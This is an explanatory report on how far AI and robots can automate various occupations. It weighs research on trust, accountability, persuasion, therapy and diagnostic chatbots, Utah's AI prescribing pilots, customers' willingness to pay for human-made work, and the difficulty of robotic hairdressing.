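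A near-average score shows only a job's place in the ranking, so it should not be read as a low score. Euronews (2026) lists absolute figures for software by job group, taken from Anthropic's March study. In theory, AI could cover 3.9 per cent of grounds maintenance, 16.9 per cent of construction and 18.2 per cent of personal care, but 28.5 per cent of healthcare support and 31.6 per cent of protective services. Care workers are more exposed to software than their rank suggests, probably because they have more records to keep.

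A family average can also be a poor guide to a single occupation. Tree pruners are among the twenty occupations with the highest individual robot scores, well above their family's average of 0.69, while telemarketers score even lower than the sales average of −1.00. The 1.12 for electricians is a family average too, so a score for electricians alone would be more useful.

The trades in the table are protected mostly because robots cannot do much of the work on site, and where they can, they usually cost too much. Both barriers have been falling slowly, at 2 and 3 per cent a year. At that pace, today's apprentices would have work for most of a career. But Anthropic's low ratings for repair and the other index's high scores differ most for these occupations, so a breakthrough in robot dexterity would change their prospects more than any other occupation's.

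Clergy and judges have the opposite profile. Robots are irrelevant to them, and much of their work consists of reading, writing and speaking. Legal work ranks second among job families for exposure to software. It falls to tenth when Sartor and colleagues rank families by the share of tasks that language models complete to workers' satisfaction, because workers rejected about half of the legal answers. That gap is likely to narrow as models improve. The law and the moral limit that Susskind describes protect judges' jobs, but not those of the clerks who prepare their papers.

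Athletes, like chess players, are protected from automation because spectators want to watch people compete. This protects only the few jobs held by competitors whom spectators will pay to see.

Occupations protected from automation in several ways are safer than those protected in only one, even when their scores are similar. Few people care who repairs their roof as long as it stops leaking, so a cheap robot that could work on any roof would leave roofers with little other protection. An equally skilled robot on a hospital ward would still face licensing rules, questions about who is liable for mistakes, and patients who might not want it to touch them.

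## Work that depends on trust and accountability

Trust is a common reason for expecting nurses, therapists, teachers and judges to keep their work, and it can mean confidence, a relationship or accountability. A patient may be confident that a nurse will give the right dose, and may also want the particular nurse who has looked after them all week. If the dose is wrong, the patient can sue the hospital and complain to a regulator, which can take away the nurse's licence. Each kind of trust keeps tasks with people for a different reason, and a machine can overcome some of those reasons more easily than others.

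### Confidence, relationship and accountability

Confidence in the results keeps a task with a person when customers expect a machine to make more mistakes. It matters most where customers can't check the work themselves. Parents rarely see a lesson, for example, so they rely on the teacher's training and the school's record. A machine can build up a record too, so this protection from automation should weaken as machines improve and more people try them.

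In therapy and teaching, the relationship is part of the service. A therapy client has to be willing to say things they have told nobody else, and may not want to start again with a new therapist. A pupil may work harder for a teacher whose good opinion matters to them. A more accurate machine would not have this advantage unless people could form a similar bond with it. Judging is different, because a judge who knows the defendant personally normally has to hand over the case.

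Accountability concerns what happens after a mistake. A regulator can strike off a nurse, a court can order a hospital to pay damages, and an appeal court can overturn a sentence after reading the judge's reasons. The company that sells a program can pay damages, but the threat of losing a career can't make the program more careful. This is a practical reason to want a person in charge, separate from Susskind's moral limit, the view that only a person may judge a person.

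### Connective labour

The sociologist Allison Pugh makes the case for relationships in her 2024 book *The Last Human Job*. In UVA Today's *Q&A*, she defines connective labour as "the work of seeing the other". A review by Levy (2025), also titled *The Last Human Job*, describes it as bearing witness to someone's circumstances and reflecting that understanding back to them. A nurse does this when she notices that a patient is more afraid of going home than of the operation, and says so. Public Books' *The Unique Magic That Happens When Two People Come Together* describes the work as collaborative, because the nurse can't do it alone if the patient doesn't feel understood.

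*The Last Human Job* (Pugh, Princeton University Press, 2024) draws on in-depth interviews with, and observation of, physicians, teachers, coaches, chaplains, therapists, caregivers and hairdressers. Some of these occupations are well paid and others badly paid, and Levy finds the same work in jobs from physician to funeral director. Task lists mostly omit this work, which supports the complaint that exposure scores leave out part of what workers do.

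Pugh's larger claim, according to the review in La Vie des idées (2025), is that machines cannot take over the connections between workers and clients. Interviews can show that both groups value being understood, but finding out whether clients would do worse with a machine requires comparing clients served by people with clients served by machines. Such a connection may also do little to protect a job from automation, even if people value it. Pugh argues that shoppers lose something when they stop talking to a cashier, but many use the self-checkout anyway.

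### Persuading strangers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. They tested whether skilled human persuaders have an advantage over AI in conversation, as they should if people trust other people more readily than machines. In the first three, participants rated a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI model, without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

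The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did an average of eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with the control group, and how much further the AI models moved it.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
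|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Debaters trained for eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. This coaching narrowed the AI's lead but did not eliminate it. A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Its advantage therefore seems to come from fitting more claims into a conversation (about 37, against 12 under these limits), and there is little sign that people found each message more trustworthy.

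In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased average donations by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. Participants also rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to.

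When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not statistically detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

These results suggest that people don't need a human partner to believe what they read or feel understood, at least when the partner is a stranger. They are weaker evidence about established relationships, because no participant knew their partner, and a friend or family doctor might do better than a canvasser. The study also did not measure how people respond when they know they are talking to a machine. Participants could barely recognise false claims. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate was almost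 unrelated to whether participants felt the partner had made things up. If people can't tell when their confidence is misplaced, it does little to protect them, which strengthens the case for making somebody answerable for what the machine tells them.

### Therapists and doctors

A Swedish trial, *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring, 2026), tested whether knowing the source of therapy feedback matters. The researchers randomly assigned 263 adults to six groups. Four groups took a nine-week online course and received written feedback on their exercises about once a week. Two of these got feedback from human therapists, and two got feedback drafted by a language model. A psychologist checked every AI message and changed none. In each pair, the researchers told one group the truth about the source and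 misled the other. Of the remaining two groups, one took the course without feedback and the other went on a waiting list.

Before treatment, 74 per cent of people rated human feedback as more credible, and 14 per cent favoured the AI. Symptoms in both sets of groups fell from about 40 to the twenties on a 68-point scale. But neither the true source nor the stated one made a detectable difference to symptoms or to how strong a bond participants felt with whoever was writing to them.

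This study is weaker evidence for AI than it looks. After adjustment, people with human feedback did 1.15 points better, with a plausible range from 3.6 points in the AI's favour to 5.9 points in the humans'. The preset standard for calling the AI no worse was ruling out a gap of 3.3 points, which the results did not do. The study was planned for 480 participants, but only 96 of the 176 people who received feedback completed the final questionnaire. People who took the course without any feedback also did about as well as those who got it, so the human feedback may have added little, in which case matching it would prove little.

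Studies of chatbots that act as therapists also suggest that users can form a bond with them. In a trial described in *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, users of a chatbot called Therabot rated its empathy and trustworthiness as comparable to a human therapist's. According to *The Digital Mirror*, the trial enrolled 210 patients and tested a month of treatment. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (2026) cites several similar findings but notes that researchers know less about how such a bond develops in everyday use.

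The bond may also matter less to users than Pugh's account implies. *Like a Therapist, But Not* (2026) analysed Reddit posts about using AI for mental health support. On a scale from 0 to 1, how positive a post was had an association of 0.93 with whether the AI helped with the right tasks, and 0.12 with the strength of the bond. Posts that combined a strong bond with negative feelings often described addiction or dependence. However, these users had already been willing to try AI for support.

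In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) had 100 patients at a Boston clinic text with AMIE, Google's diagnostic AI, up to five days before an urgent appointment. The eventual diagnosis was on AMIE's list of possible diagnoses in 90 per cent of the 98 cases they could follow up, but came first in 56 per cent. Clinicians who did not know whether AMIE or a doctor had produced each assessment rated AMIE's diagnoses about as highly as the doctors', but found the doctors' treatment plans more practical and cost-effective.

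Patients felt more positive about AI after talking with AMIE, and in interviews many said it made them feel understood. They also wanted it used only for routine problems, not emergencies. The study had no comparison group, the volunteers were younger than the clinic's usual urgent patients, and a doctor watched every conversation live. AMIE took over much of the history-taking, and doctors said this let them build rapport faster and spend more of the visit on advice.

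### Licences and liability

Licensing and liability laws both favour human workers over machines. A licensing law bars machines from a task, however cheaply they could do it. In the United States, for example, state and federal laws allow only licensed professionals to prescribe drugs. Liability law allows a machine to do the task but makes somebody pay for its mistakes, which adds to the cost of using it.

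Suppose a doctor charges $15 to renew a prescription, and one renewal in 100,000 causes harm that costs $1 million. That risk adds an average of $10 per renewal, for a total of $25. A machine that charges $1 but causes harm twice as often adds $20 in risk, for a total of $21, so it is still cheaper. Liability therefore protects the doctor's job only if the machine is much less safe, or if insurers can't estimate how safe it is and charge more to cover the uncertainty.

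Utah is testing the effects of lifting the licensing ban on AI while keeping liability in place. Under the Utah Code, the state can sign an agreement that lets a company use AI in ways a law would otherwise prohibit. Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program* reports that the first prescribing pilot, with a company called Doctronic, includes exceptions to the laws on professional licensing, scope of practice and telehealth prescribing. Each agreement lasts up to 12 months, with at most two one-year extensions. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state wants to gather evidence on whether the rules should change.

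All three prescribing pilots in the table start with a doctor approving every prescription and then relax the checks.

| Company | What the AI may do | Doctor approves first | Later stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renew nearly 200 common medicines | 250 renewals in each group of medicines | AI sends renewals straight to the pharmacist |
| Legion Health | Renew some psychiatric medicines | 250 renewals | Doctors check the next 1,000 afterwards, then monthly samples |
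| Nolla Health | Prescribe acne creams and gels to new patients | 100 patients | Doctors check daily afterwards for 500 patients, then a weekly sample |

A company moves to the next stage only if its AI agrees with the doctors often enough. For Legion, PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients* reports thresholds of more than 98 per cent in the first stage and more than 99 per cent in the second. Nolla's pilot goes furthest because its AI starts new treatments, though it may choose only from approved skin treatments for adults without severe acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) cites the company's own figure that clinicians agreed with over 96 per cent of the AI's recommendations. Agreement is a limited test because a doctor who skims the AI's suggestions will agree with nearly all of them.

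About three months after Doctronic's tool went live, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no serious safety incidents, some weaknesses when testers deliberately attacked the system, and no robust evidence of benefits. Doctors were still approving every request at that point.

The medical profession has pushed back. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the head of Utah's medical licensing board learned of the pilot from the news, and that 11 board members asked the state in March to halt it. The board has since formed a working group that comments on new proposals. Utah can't waive federal law, and law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's system may count as a medical device needing federal approval. But the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene,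 according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI, and legislators in Iowa and Idaho have proposed licensing AI medical services.

### The firmest barrier

Accountability is the firmest of the three barriers because a better machine does not remove it. People trust a machine more as it improves, and some already form bonds with chatbots, although nobody has shown that these bonds match a relationship of many years. But every pilot in Utah keeps a doctor answerable, even at its most permissive stage. Each prescription is issued under a licensed physician's name, companies must insure or self-insure against the AI's mistakes, and patients keep the right to sue.

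Requiring a doctor to answer for each prescription preserves little of the doctor's work. If checking a renewal takes three minutes, a doctor who checks every one can handle 20 an hour, while a doctor who checks one in ten can take responsibility for 200. Doctronic's co-founder expects doctors to manage thousands more patients than they can today. Jobs that do depend on a personal relationship keep more of their hours, because a therapist, for example, can't give the same hour to ten clients separately.

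*What jobs can AI not do?* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a small, unscientific test that shows the same split between being accountable for work and doing it. When asked which jobs should never go to AI, ChatGPT listed judges, surgeons and the accountants who sign statutory accounts, but offered to do drafting and summarising itself. Its list changed each time, so the answers are only an illustration.

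The number of jobs that accountability protects depends on what the rules require of the accountable person. Requiring a doctor to approve each prescription protects far more work than requiring only that a doctor be responsible for it, and Utah's pilot programs move from the first rule to the second within months. Judges are better protected, since courts generally expect the judge who signs a decision to have heard the case, and in many countries changing who may pass sentence would take a new law or a constitutional amendment.

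## Whether customers pay more for a human

Accountability rules can keep a doctor's name on a prescription while leaving the doctor little to do. Customers who want a person to do the whole job would protect far more work, provided they pay enough extra to cover the cost. That extra payment is the human premium in the cost rule. Experimenters have found such a premium for art prints but not for computer games, where buyers paid more for an AI's designs even when they knew no person had taken part.

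### From cheap goods to relational work

The most ambitious case for the premium comes from the economist Alex Imas (2026), in *What will be scarce?*, who expects AI to create demand for human work by making other things cheap. The reasoning has four steps:

1. AI takes over the production of ordinary goods, and their prices fall.
2. Lower prices leave people with money to spare, so in real terms they are richer.
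3. Richer people spend a growing share of their income on things they value partly for the person behind them.
4. A machine cannot replace that person without removing part of what customers are paying for, so jobs move to this "relational sector".

Imas counts teaching, nursing, childcare, therapy, hospitality, live performance and craft work as relational. The historical model is farming, which employed about 40 per cent of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2 per cent now. Machines made food cheap, but people can eat only so much, so they spent the savings on other things, and workers moved to factories and then to services.

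The third step depends on income elasticity, the percentage by which demand for something rises when income rises by 1 per cent. Suppose a household spends 10 per cent of its income on groceries and 10 per cent on restaurant meals, and its income doubles. If groceries have an elasticity of 0.5, spending on them rises by a factor of 2^0.5, or about 1.4, and their share falls to 7 per cent. Spending on restaurant meals, with an elasticity of 1.5, rises by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, and their share grows to 14 per cent. Relational work will take a growing share of spending as incomes rise only if its elasticity is above one.

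Imas relies on a 2021 paper by Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri, who attribute more than 75 per cent of past shifts between sectors to rising incomes and the rest to changing prices. In 2022, the richest fifth of American households spent about 4.3 times as much overall as the poorest fifth, with a much larger ratio for dining out, entertainment and education. These figures show what rich people buy when machines cannot yet do the work well. A family that hires a tutor may want only better exam results, and would then switch to software that taught better.

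Imas's opening example, Starbucks, has a similar problem. The company automated more of its coffee-making, decided this was a mistake, and now employs more baristas per store. Its chief executive credits handwritten notes on cups, but also ceramic cups and better seats, so nobody can tell how much the extra baristas contributed.

Imas predicts only that relational work will remain a large part of the economy in rich countries, not that workers will keep their present share of national income. Education, care, hospitality and similar services already employ nearly 50 million Americans. Countries that depend on making commodities for richer ones may fare worse.

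### Wanting what others cannot have

Many relational goods are status goods, which people value partly because they show rank or because others cannot have them. Imas thinks people rarely have enough of such goods, though they can have enough food, and therefore expects relational goods to have a high income elasticity.

Imas and Madarász (2023), in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, put the second of these motives into a formula. The value of an object to its owner is

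v + α (w − v)

where v is what the object is worth to the owner for its own sake, w is what it is worth to a person who wants it more but cannot have it, and α is the strength of the motive. If a print is worth $4 to its owner and $6 to somebody who missed out, and α is 0.5, the owner will pay 4 + 0.5 × 2 = $5. Nobody else has to see the print. This separates the motive from showing off, which a convincing fake diamond would serve as well as a real one.

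The two economists tested the idea in four experiments, each with an item that participants could not easily buy elsewhere:

| Participants | Item | Who missed out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 118 | T-shirt, at a random price | One to three people in each group of four to eight, by the roll of a die | Median offer of $5, against $2.50 with nobody excluded |
| 274 | T-shirt, at auction | The same | Four bidders left from a group of six bid nearly 60% more than six bidders with nobody excluded |
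| 446 | Art print | Up to three others, by the toss of a coin for each | Offers 68 cents higher with three coins than with one, if the others wanted the print at least as much |
| 100 | Art print | 40 of the 100, at random | Median offer of $6, against $4 with nobody excluded |

Two of the results indicate that people paid more because others who wanted the item would go without it, and not just because it was scarce. In the auctions, bids were about the same when the people who wanted the T-shirt least were excluded as when nobody was. In the third experiment, extra coins had no effect on participants who knew that the others wanted the print less than they did.

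Imas describes both the first and last results as roughly a doubling, but in the last one the median offer rose by half. It nearly doubled, from $5 to $9, only among the 53 per cent of participants who offered more when others lost their chance. Another 22 per cent offered less.

None of these experiments involved a machine. Imas and Graelin Mandel later tested the link to human work by having people bid for physical art prints after reading how much AI had contributed. Making a print the only copy, instead of one of many, raised its value by 44 per cent if a person had made it and by 21 per cent if an AI had. Imas attributes the difference to bidders thinking of AI work as something a machine could always produce again, however few copies exist. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (McGurk and Khachaturov, 2026) reports that the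 bids also fell sharply with even a little AI involvement.

People's preference for human work also depends on whether they see it beside AI work. Columbia Business School describes experiments with 28 images, half of them lesser-known works by artists such as Gauguin and Warhol and half AI imitations. Most people could not tell the two apart, so the researchers could test the effect of the labels. A "human-made" label helped mainly when the image appeared beside one labeled as AI. *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* reports that the penalty for AI art is largest in ratings of skill and monetary value, and weakens considerably when people do not compare the two kinds directly. A gallery can show both kinds side by side, but someone who needs a picture for a leaflet may never compare them.

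Sales of AI art do not closely match the experiments. In 2025, Stanford Graduate School of Business reported that AI images increased total sales on one online platform and displaced human artists. Scientific American reported that a Christie's auction of AI art that year made more than $700,000, above the auction house's estimates, despite protests from about 6,000 artists. Collectors will evidently also pay for rare AI work, at least when a famous auction house is selling it.

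### Musicians and player pianos

Musicians have competed with machines for more than a century. *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch*, Adam Ozimek's essay for the Economic Innovation Group, starts with the player piano, which Edwin Votey invented in 1895. It read music from holes in a paper roll and needed a person only to pump the pedals. Hotels and bars still hire pianists, while hardly anyone uses the machine. Recordings were a stronger competitor. In the late 1920s, after *The Jazz Singer* brought synchronised music to full-length films, musicians campaigned against "canned music". Cinema accompanists lost their work, but over 200,000 Americans now earn a living as musicians or composers, more than at any time since 1850.

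A reader's comment beneath the essay points out that the population has grown faster than the number of musicians. Since 1900, the population has risen more than four and a half times and the number of musicians only two and a half times, so America has little more than half as many musicians per head. Americans are also several times richer than they were in 1900, which should have raised demand for musicians if live music had a high income elasticity. However, the number of musicians doesn't measure spending on live music, since amplifiers let one band fill a stadium. The figures show that recordings did not wipe out the occupation, but they don't show the growing share of jobs that Imas's argument predicts.

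Ozimek makes a weaker claim than Imas. He calls the human touch a "normal good", which means only that people want more of it as they get richer (an income elasticity above zero). He also concedes that hard evidence is scarce. Some of his other examples, such as the waiters who still have jobs although tablets can take orders, and the 3.2 million cashiers, may have survived for reasons other than a taste for human company. A shop might keep its cashiers because self-checkout machines break down or make theft easier.

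Craftsmen are harder for Imas to explain, since factories destroyed much of their trade while incomes were rising. Imas answers that most households were still too poor to pay extra for a handmade chair when a cheap one did the job, and expects demand for handmade goods to return when the basics cost very little.

In *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, the economist Philip Trammell doubts that people will spend a larger share of their income on human labor as they get richer. The rich have spent more than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages, and people today are hundreds of times richer, yet performers still receive only a tiny share of total spending. The entire American arts, entertainment and recreation sector makes up 1.1 per cent of GDP, and its wages less than 0.6 per cent.

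Trammell's explanation is that people keep inventing new things to buy. Mongolians came to spend their money on cars and smartphones, though an economist there in the year 1000 might have predicted that they would one day have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend the rest on singers. Coca-Cola lost market share in the same way, even though only one company can make it. Its original drink fell from over half of American soda sales in 1940 to under a fifth today because other companies kept inventing alternatives.

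Human company also takes the customer's time, so better machine-made entertainment can reduce what people will pay for it. Suppose an evening with a live pianist is worth $30 to someone whose best alternative is worth $10. That person will pay up to $20 for a ticket. If new machine-made entertainment is worth $35 to them, they will stay at home even if the ticket is free. This argument is strong for entertainment and weaker for care, because a patient who needs washing spends about the same time whether a nurse or a robot does it.

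Trammell concludes that a preference for human work will slow the fall in workers' share of income but not reverse it. Imas accepts that the share may fall, so they disagree mainly about how much work this preference will support. Trammell's explanation, which relies on inventions, fits the past better, but most of those inventions did not compete with nurses or teachers, who make up much of Imas's relational sector.

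### Games designed by people and by AI

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, built a small market to test whether customers prefer human work. In the first of three studies, 296 people each designed three computer games by sending instructions to an AI coding agent. They started from a plain black-and-white game and had three rounds of changes, testing the result each time. For comparison, a language model sent the same agent a single message with its own idea for a game and could not test or improve the result.

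Each participant then stated the most they would pay, up to $1, to play a finished game for at least a minute instead of the plain one. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had offered more than that paid the price and played the game, so nobody gained by understating what it was worth to them. On average, participants offered 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the games people had designed.

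The researchers also recruited 180 professionals, including game developers and graphic designers, and another 549 customers. These customers rated the professionals' games above the amateurs' but below the AI's, which they found more fun, more polished and more creative. Both groups of designers had expected their games to beat the AI's, the amateurs by 9 cents and the professionals by 17 cents.

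Some customers learned who had designed each game and others did not. Across the studies, the AI's lead was 6.8 cents among customers who did not know and 6.0 cents among those who did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Informed customers in the third study correctly recalled the designer for 92.8 per cent of games, so inattention does not explain this result. Knowing that their money would go to the human designer also made no difference.

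This is the best evidence against a general human premium, because participants made real purchases and the experiment changed only what they knew. But they played for about a minute, spent cents, and never met the designers. Conlon and Schwardmann say familiarity between a designer and a customer might bring out a preference that a label does not, and they are unsure whether the result extends to star musicians or authors.

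The human designers also used AI to write the code, and the label told customers so. If even a little AI use puts buyers off, as in the art auctions, customers may not have seen either kind of game as properly human. The experiment therefore shows that customers would not pay extra for a human directing an AI, but it did not test what they would pay for a game people had written without AI.

### Errands, therapy and parcels

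A survey published in November 2026 found that people wanted AI to do much more of some tasks than others. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) gave 289 American adults nine scenarios each from a set of 45. Participants rated how much of each task they would want an AI to do if it could do everything, from 0 (none) to 4 (all of it). The average was 2.40 for travel, 2.37 for communication, 1.93 for creative work and 1.51 for mental health and emotional support. Participants wanted no AI at all in 31.8 per cent of the mental health ratings, against 10.4 per cent for travel.

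On a five-point scale, trust averaged 3.02 for an AI alone, 3.41 for a human worker and 3.43 for the two together. Many participants wanted an AI to do much of the work while they kept the final say. One wanted it to find times for an appointment but ask before booking. However, only 8.8 per cent of the written answers included explicit requests for approval or control, while 66.2 per cent included requests for some form of help or collaboration from the AI.

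The survey is weak evidence that customers would pay more for a human because participants priced only the automated version. They would typically make a single payment of $10, or $5 for mental health. In many scenarios, the AI would replace the participants themselves, and someone who wants to write their own stories will not necessarily pay another person to write them. Reluctance to use AI may also fade. People who had already used AI for a task wanted it to do more, although they may have tried it because they were keener to begin with.

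Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Human or Robot?*, studied the choices customers made at 32 Chinese universities in 2024. Customers could fetch a parcel from the campus pick-up station or have it delivered by a human courier or a robot vehicle. They fetched about 97 per cent of all parcels themselves. Robots carried 57 per cent of the 241,517 parcels that were delivered.

The choice depended on what was in the parcel and what delivery cost:

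- **Embarrassment.** Customers were 11.5 percentage points more likely to choose a robot for condoms, lingerie and sex toys, presumably because a robot does not judge them.
- **Weather.** Rain, snow and extreme temperatures made them 1.6 points less likely to choose a robot.
- **Value.** They chose robots slightly more often for expensive goods. Li and colleagues report a rise of 0.97 per cent for each 1 per cent increase in value, but their calculation uses the logarithm of value, so a parcel worth ten times as much is only one or two points more likely to go by robot.
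- **Price.** When one station cut the price of a human courier from 2 yuan to 1, the robots' share fell by 27 points. When another made human couriers free instead of charging 1 yuan, it fell by 20.

A yuan is worth about 14 American cents. If such a small sum changed so many decisions, few of these customers can have felt strongly about having a person at the door. They also tended to repeat their previous choice, which could be habit or a stable preference.

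### What the person adds

The type of product explains much of the disagreement. Customers can judge a parcel delivery or a game they play for a minute without thinking about who provided it. The maker matters more to someone buying an art print, and therapy clients are partly paying for another person's attention.

The cases divide similarly by whether the customer gains status. Mandel's bidders could own the only copy of a print, but games buyers could not do the same, because anyone can copy a computer game. Li and colleagues cite research in which customers of luxury services were less keen on robots because being served by one did not give them the sense of superiority they wanted.

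Live presence may matter as well. The pianist in the hotel bar is in the room, while the game designers were strangers the customers never saw. Donors also communicated only by text with the professional canvassers who raised less money for charity than the AI. But presence is not enough by itself. The musicians who accompanied silent films were in the room too, and they lost their jobs because the audience had come for the film. None of these experiments varied presence alone, so its effect is still a guess.

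These differences weaken Imas's forecast, because the strongest experiments concern status, which most relational jobs do not depend on. Exclusivity can support high prices, but only for a few sellers, since most people must go without. Few patients value a nurse for being unavailable to others. The 50 million jobs in education, care and hospitality depend on human presence and relationships, and researchers have not yet measured what customers would pay for these if a machine did the work equally well.

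McGurk and Khachaturov also expect a narrow market. They distinguish the value of a human relationship, human origin and human responsibility. They predict that some of this work will command high prices but employ only a limited number of workers. They point out that industrialisation did not generally make skilled craftsmen's work more valuable, and that nobody has yet shown that demand for human-made goods rises with their price.

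### Proof of human origin

Customers can pay extra for human work only if they can recognise it. Conlon and Schwardmann asked customers to estimate the likelihood that a person had designed each game, without telling them who had. The average estimate was 59.3 per cent for the AI's games and 58.2 per cent for the human ones. Doubt about a painting's origin can matter even when it looks perfect. Ozimek gives the example of a supposed Picasso, sold for $2 million, that turned out in 2008 to be a forgery. The owner was unhappy even though it was an exact visual copy.

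Fakes reduce what honest sellers can charge. Suppose buyers would pay $14 for a human-made print and $10 for an AI-made one, but half the prints sold as human-made are fakes. Buyers who know this but cannot tell which is which will offer about $12, so the honest artist loses half of the $4 premium. Some artists will then give up, which raises the share of fakes and lowers the price again.

A reliable label would prevent this, but someone has to pay for it. If certification costs an artist $1,000 a year and the premium is $4 a print, the artist must sell 250 prints a year to cover the cost. McGurk and Khachaturov want governments to treat proof of human origin as part of the infrastructure of work, with privacy-protecting records that workers can move between platforms and independent auditors can check. They fear that without such a system, certification will mainly serve luxury brands.

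The need for proof that a human did the work varies by occupation. A bar's customers can see the pianist, and employers can check nurses' licences. Labels identifying human work matter most for work that arrives through a screen or in the post, such as illustrations, recorded music and online therapy, and for performers whom software can now imitate.

Defining "human-made" is also hard when people work with AI. A strict label would exclude an illustrator who used AI for one rough sketch, while a loose one would mislead buyers who dislike even a little AI. McGurk and Khachaturov would ask whether a person's judgement, attention or responsibility is part of what the customer is buying. This test works better for a therapist than for an illustrator, but proving that a therapist paid attention could mean monitoring the sessions, and McGurk and Khachaturov list surveillance among the main risks.

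Labeling a product as human-made will not make customers pay more if they do not care who made it. In the games market, even customers who knew whether a human or an AI had designed each game offered more for the AI-designed games.

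## Hairdressing

People still do almost all cutting and colouring of clients' hair, though robots in research laboratories have learned to comb hair, often on wigs. Salon clients can see who is cutting their hair, so hairdressers need no label to prove that a person did the work.

### The 22 tasks

O*NET OnLine's *Hairdressers, Hairstylists, and Cosmetologists* lists 22 tasks, which the table sorts into groups. The verdicts are judgements, not published scores.

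| Tasks | Can software do them? | Can robots do them? |
|---|---|---|
| Booking clients; keeping their records; taking payment | Yes, and many salons use it | Not needed |
| Ordering and displaying supplies | Ordering only | Not in a small salon |
| Analysing hair and suggesting a style; recommending cosmetics; developing new styles | Partly, but software cannot feel the hair | No |
| Selling products; training staff; treating scalp conditions and advising when to see a doctor | The talking and explaining | No |
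| Combing and setting hair; fitting and dressing wigs | No | Combing only, in laboratories |
| Washing and drying hair; massaging the scalp | No | Special-purpose machines do parts |
| Cutting hair; shaving and trimming beards; shaping eyebrows | No | A few experimental machines cut hair |
| Colouring; straightening, curling and waving | No | No |
| Facials; nails | No | Special-purpose machines paint nails |
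| Cleaning the work station and tools | No | Only in part |

Collab365's *Hairdressers, Hairstylists, and Cosmetologists*, a page on a company-run website, gives the occupation a software exposure score of 15 out of 100, with a plausible range of 12 to 21. It projects that 88 per cent of the work will stay with people. It lists cleaning work stations and sanitising tools as the most durable task, although cutting hair would probably be harder for a machine.

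Office tasks may take up little of a hairdresser's day. Suppose a stylist works eight hours and spends one on bookings, messages and records. Software that did all of this would leave eight hours for clients instead of seven, or 14 per cent more. If clients did not want more haircuts, the trade could serve them with an eighth fewer hours of work. That would eliminate some jobs, though far fewer than a machine that could cut hair would.

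In O*NET's survey, every hairdresser who replied used their hands continually or almost continually, and 78 per cent worked close enough to nearly touch the client. The survey also found that 89 per cent made repetitive movements continually or almost continually. These movements are harder to automate than their repetition suggests, because the hair lies differently at each snip.

### Why hair is hard to handle

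Hair consists of thousands of thin strands that tangle, slide over one another and fall under their own weight. Zhao, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Latent Volumetric Dynamics for Multimodal Goal-Conditioned Robot Manipulation of Hair*, explain why the usual robotics methods fail on it. Simulating every strand takes too long for a robot that has to decide on its next movement, and reconstructing the strands from camera images takes several minutes. Examples to learn from are also scarce, because tangled hair is hard to return to its starting position for another try.

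Their robot represents hair more coarsely, as a three-dimensional grid with cells about 5 millimetres wide. Each cell records whether it contains hair and which way the strands run. The grid is fine enough for combing but rather coarse for cutting, because neighbouring clipper guard sizes typically differ by about 3 millimetres.

Clients also move. If a client's head moves at 10 centimetres a second and the robot takes a tenth of a second to react, the blade will be a centimetre out of place. Clamping the head would prevent this, but few clients would accept it.

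A robot can correct a bad comb stroke more easily than a bad snip. If a haircut takes 200 snips and the robot ruins one in 200, it would finish only about 37 per cent of haircuts without a bad snip (0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Cutting the hair a little long and then trimming it, as careful hairdressers do, reduces the risk but takes longer. It also requires judging how the hair will sit once it dries, when curls spring up and make it look shorter. Hairdressers judge this partly by touch.

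### Robots that comb hair

Much of the research aims to help people who can't easily do their own hair. *Design and Evaluation of a Hair Combing System* (Dennler, Shin and colleagues, 2021) describes a general-purpose robot arm that found the hair in an image, proposed paths through it and followed one. The researchers tested the paths with 48 people and showed videos of the robot combing to another 30.

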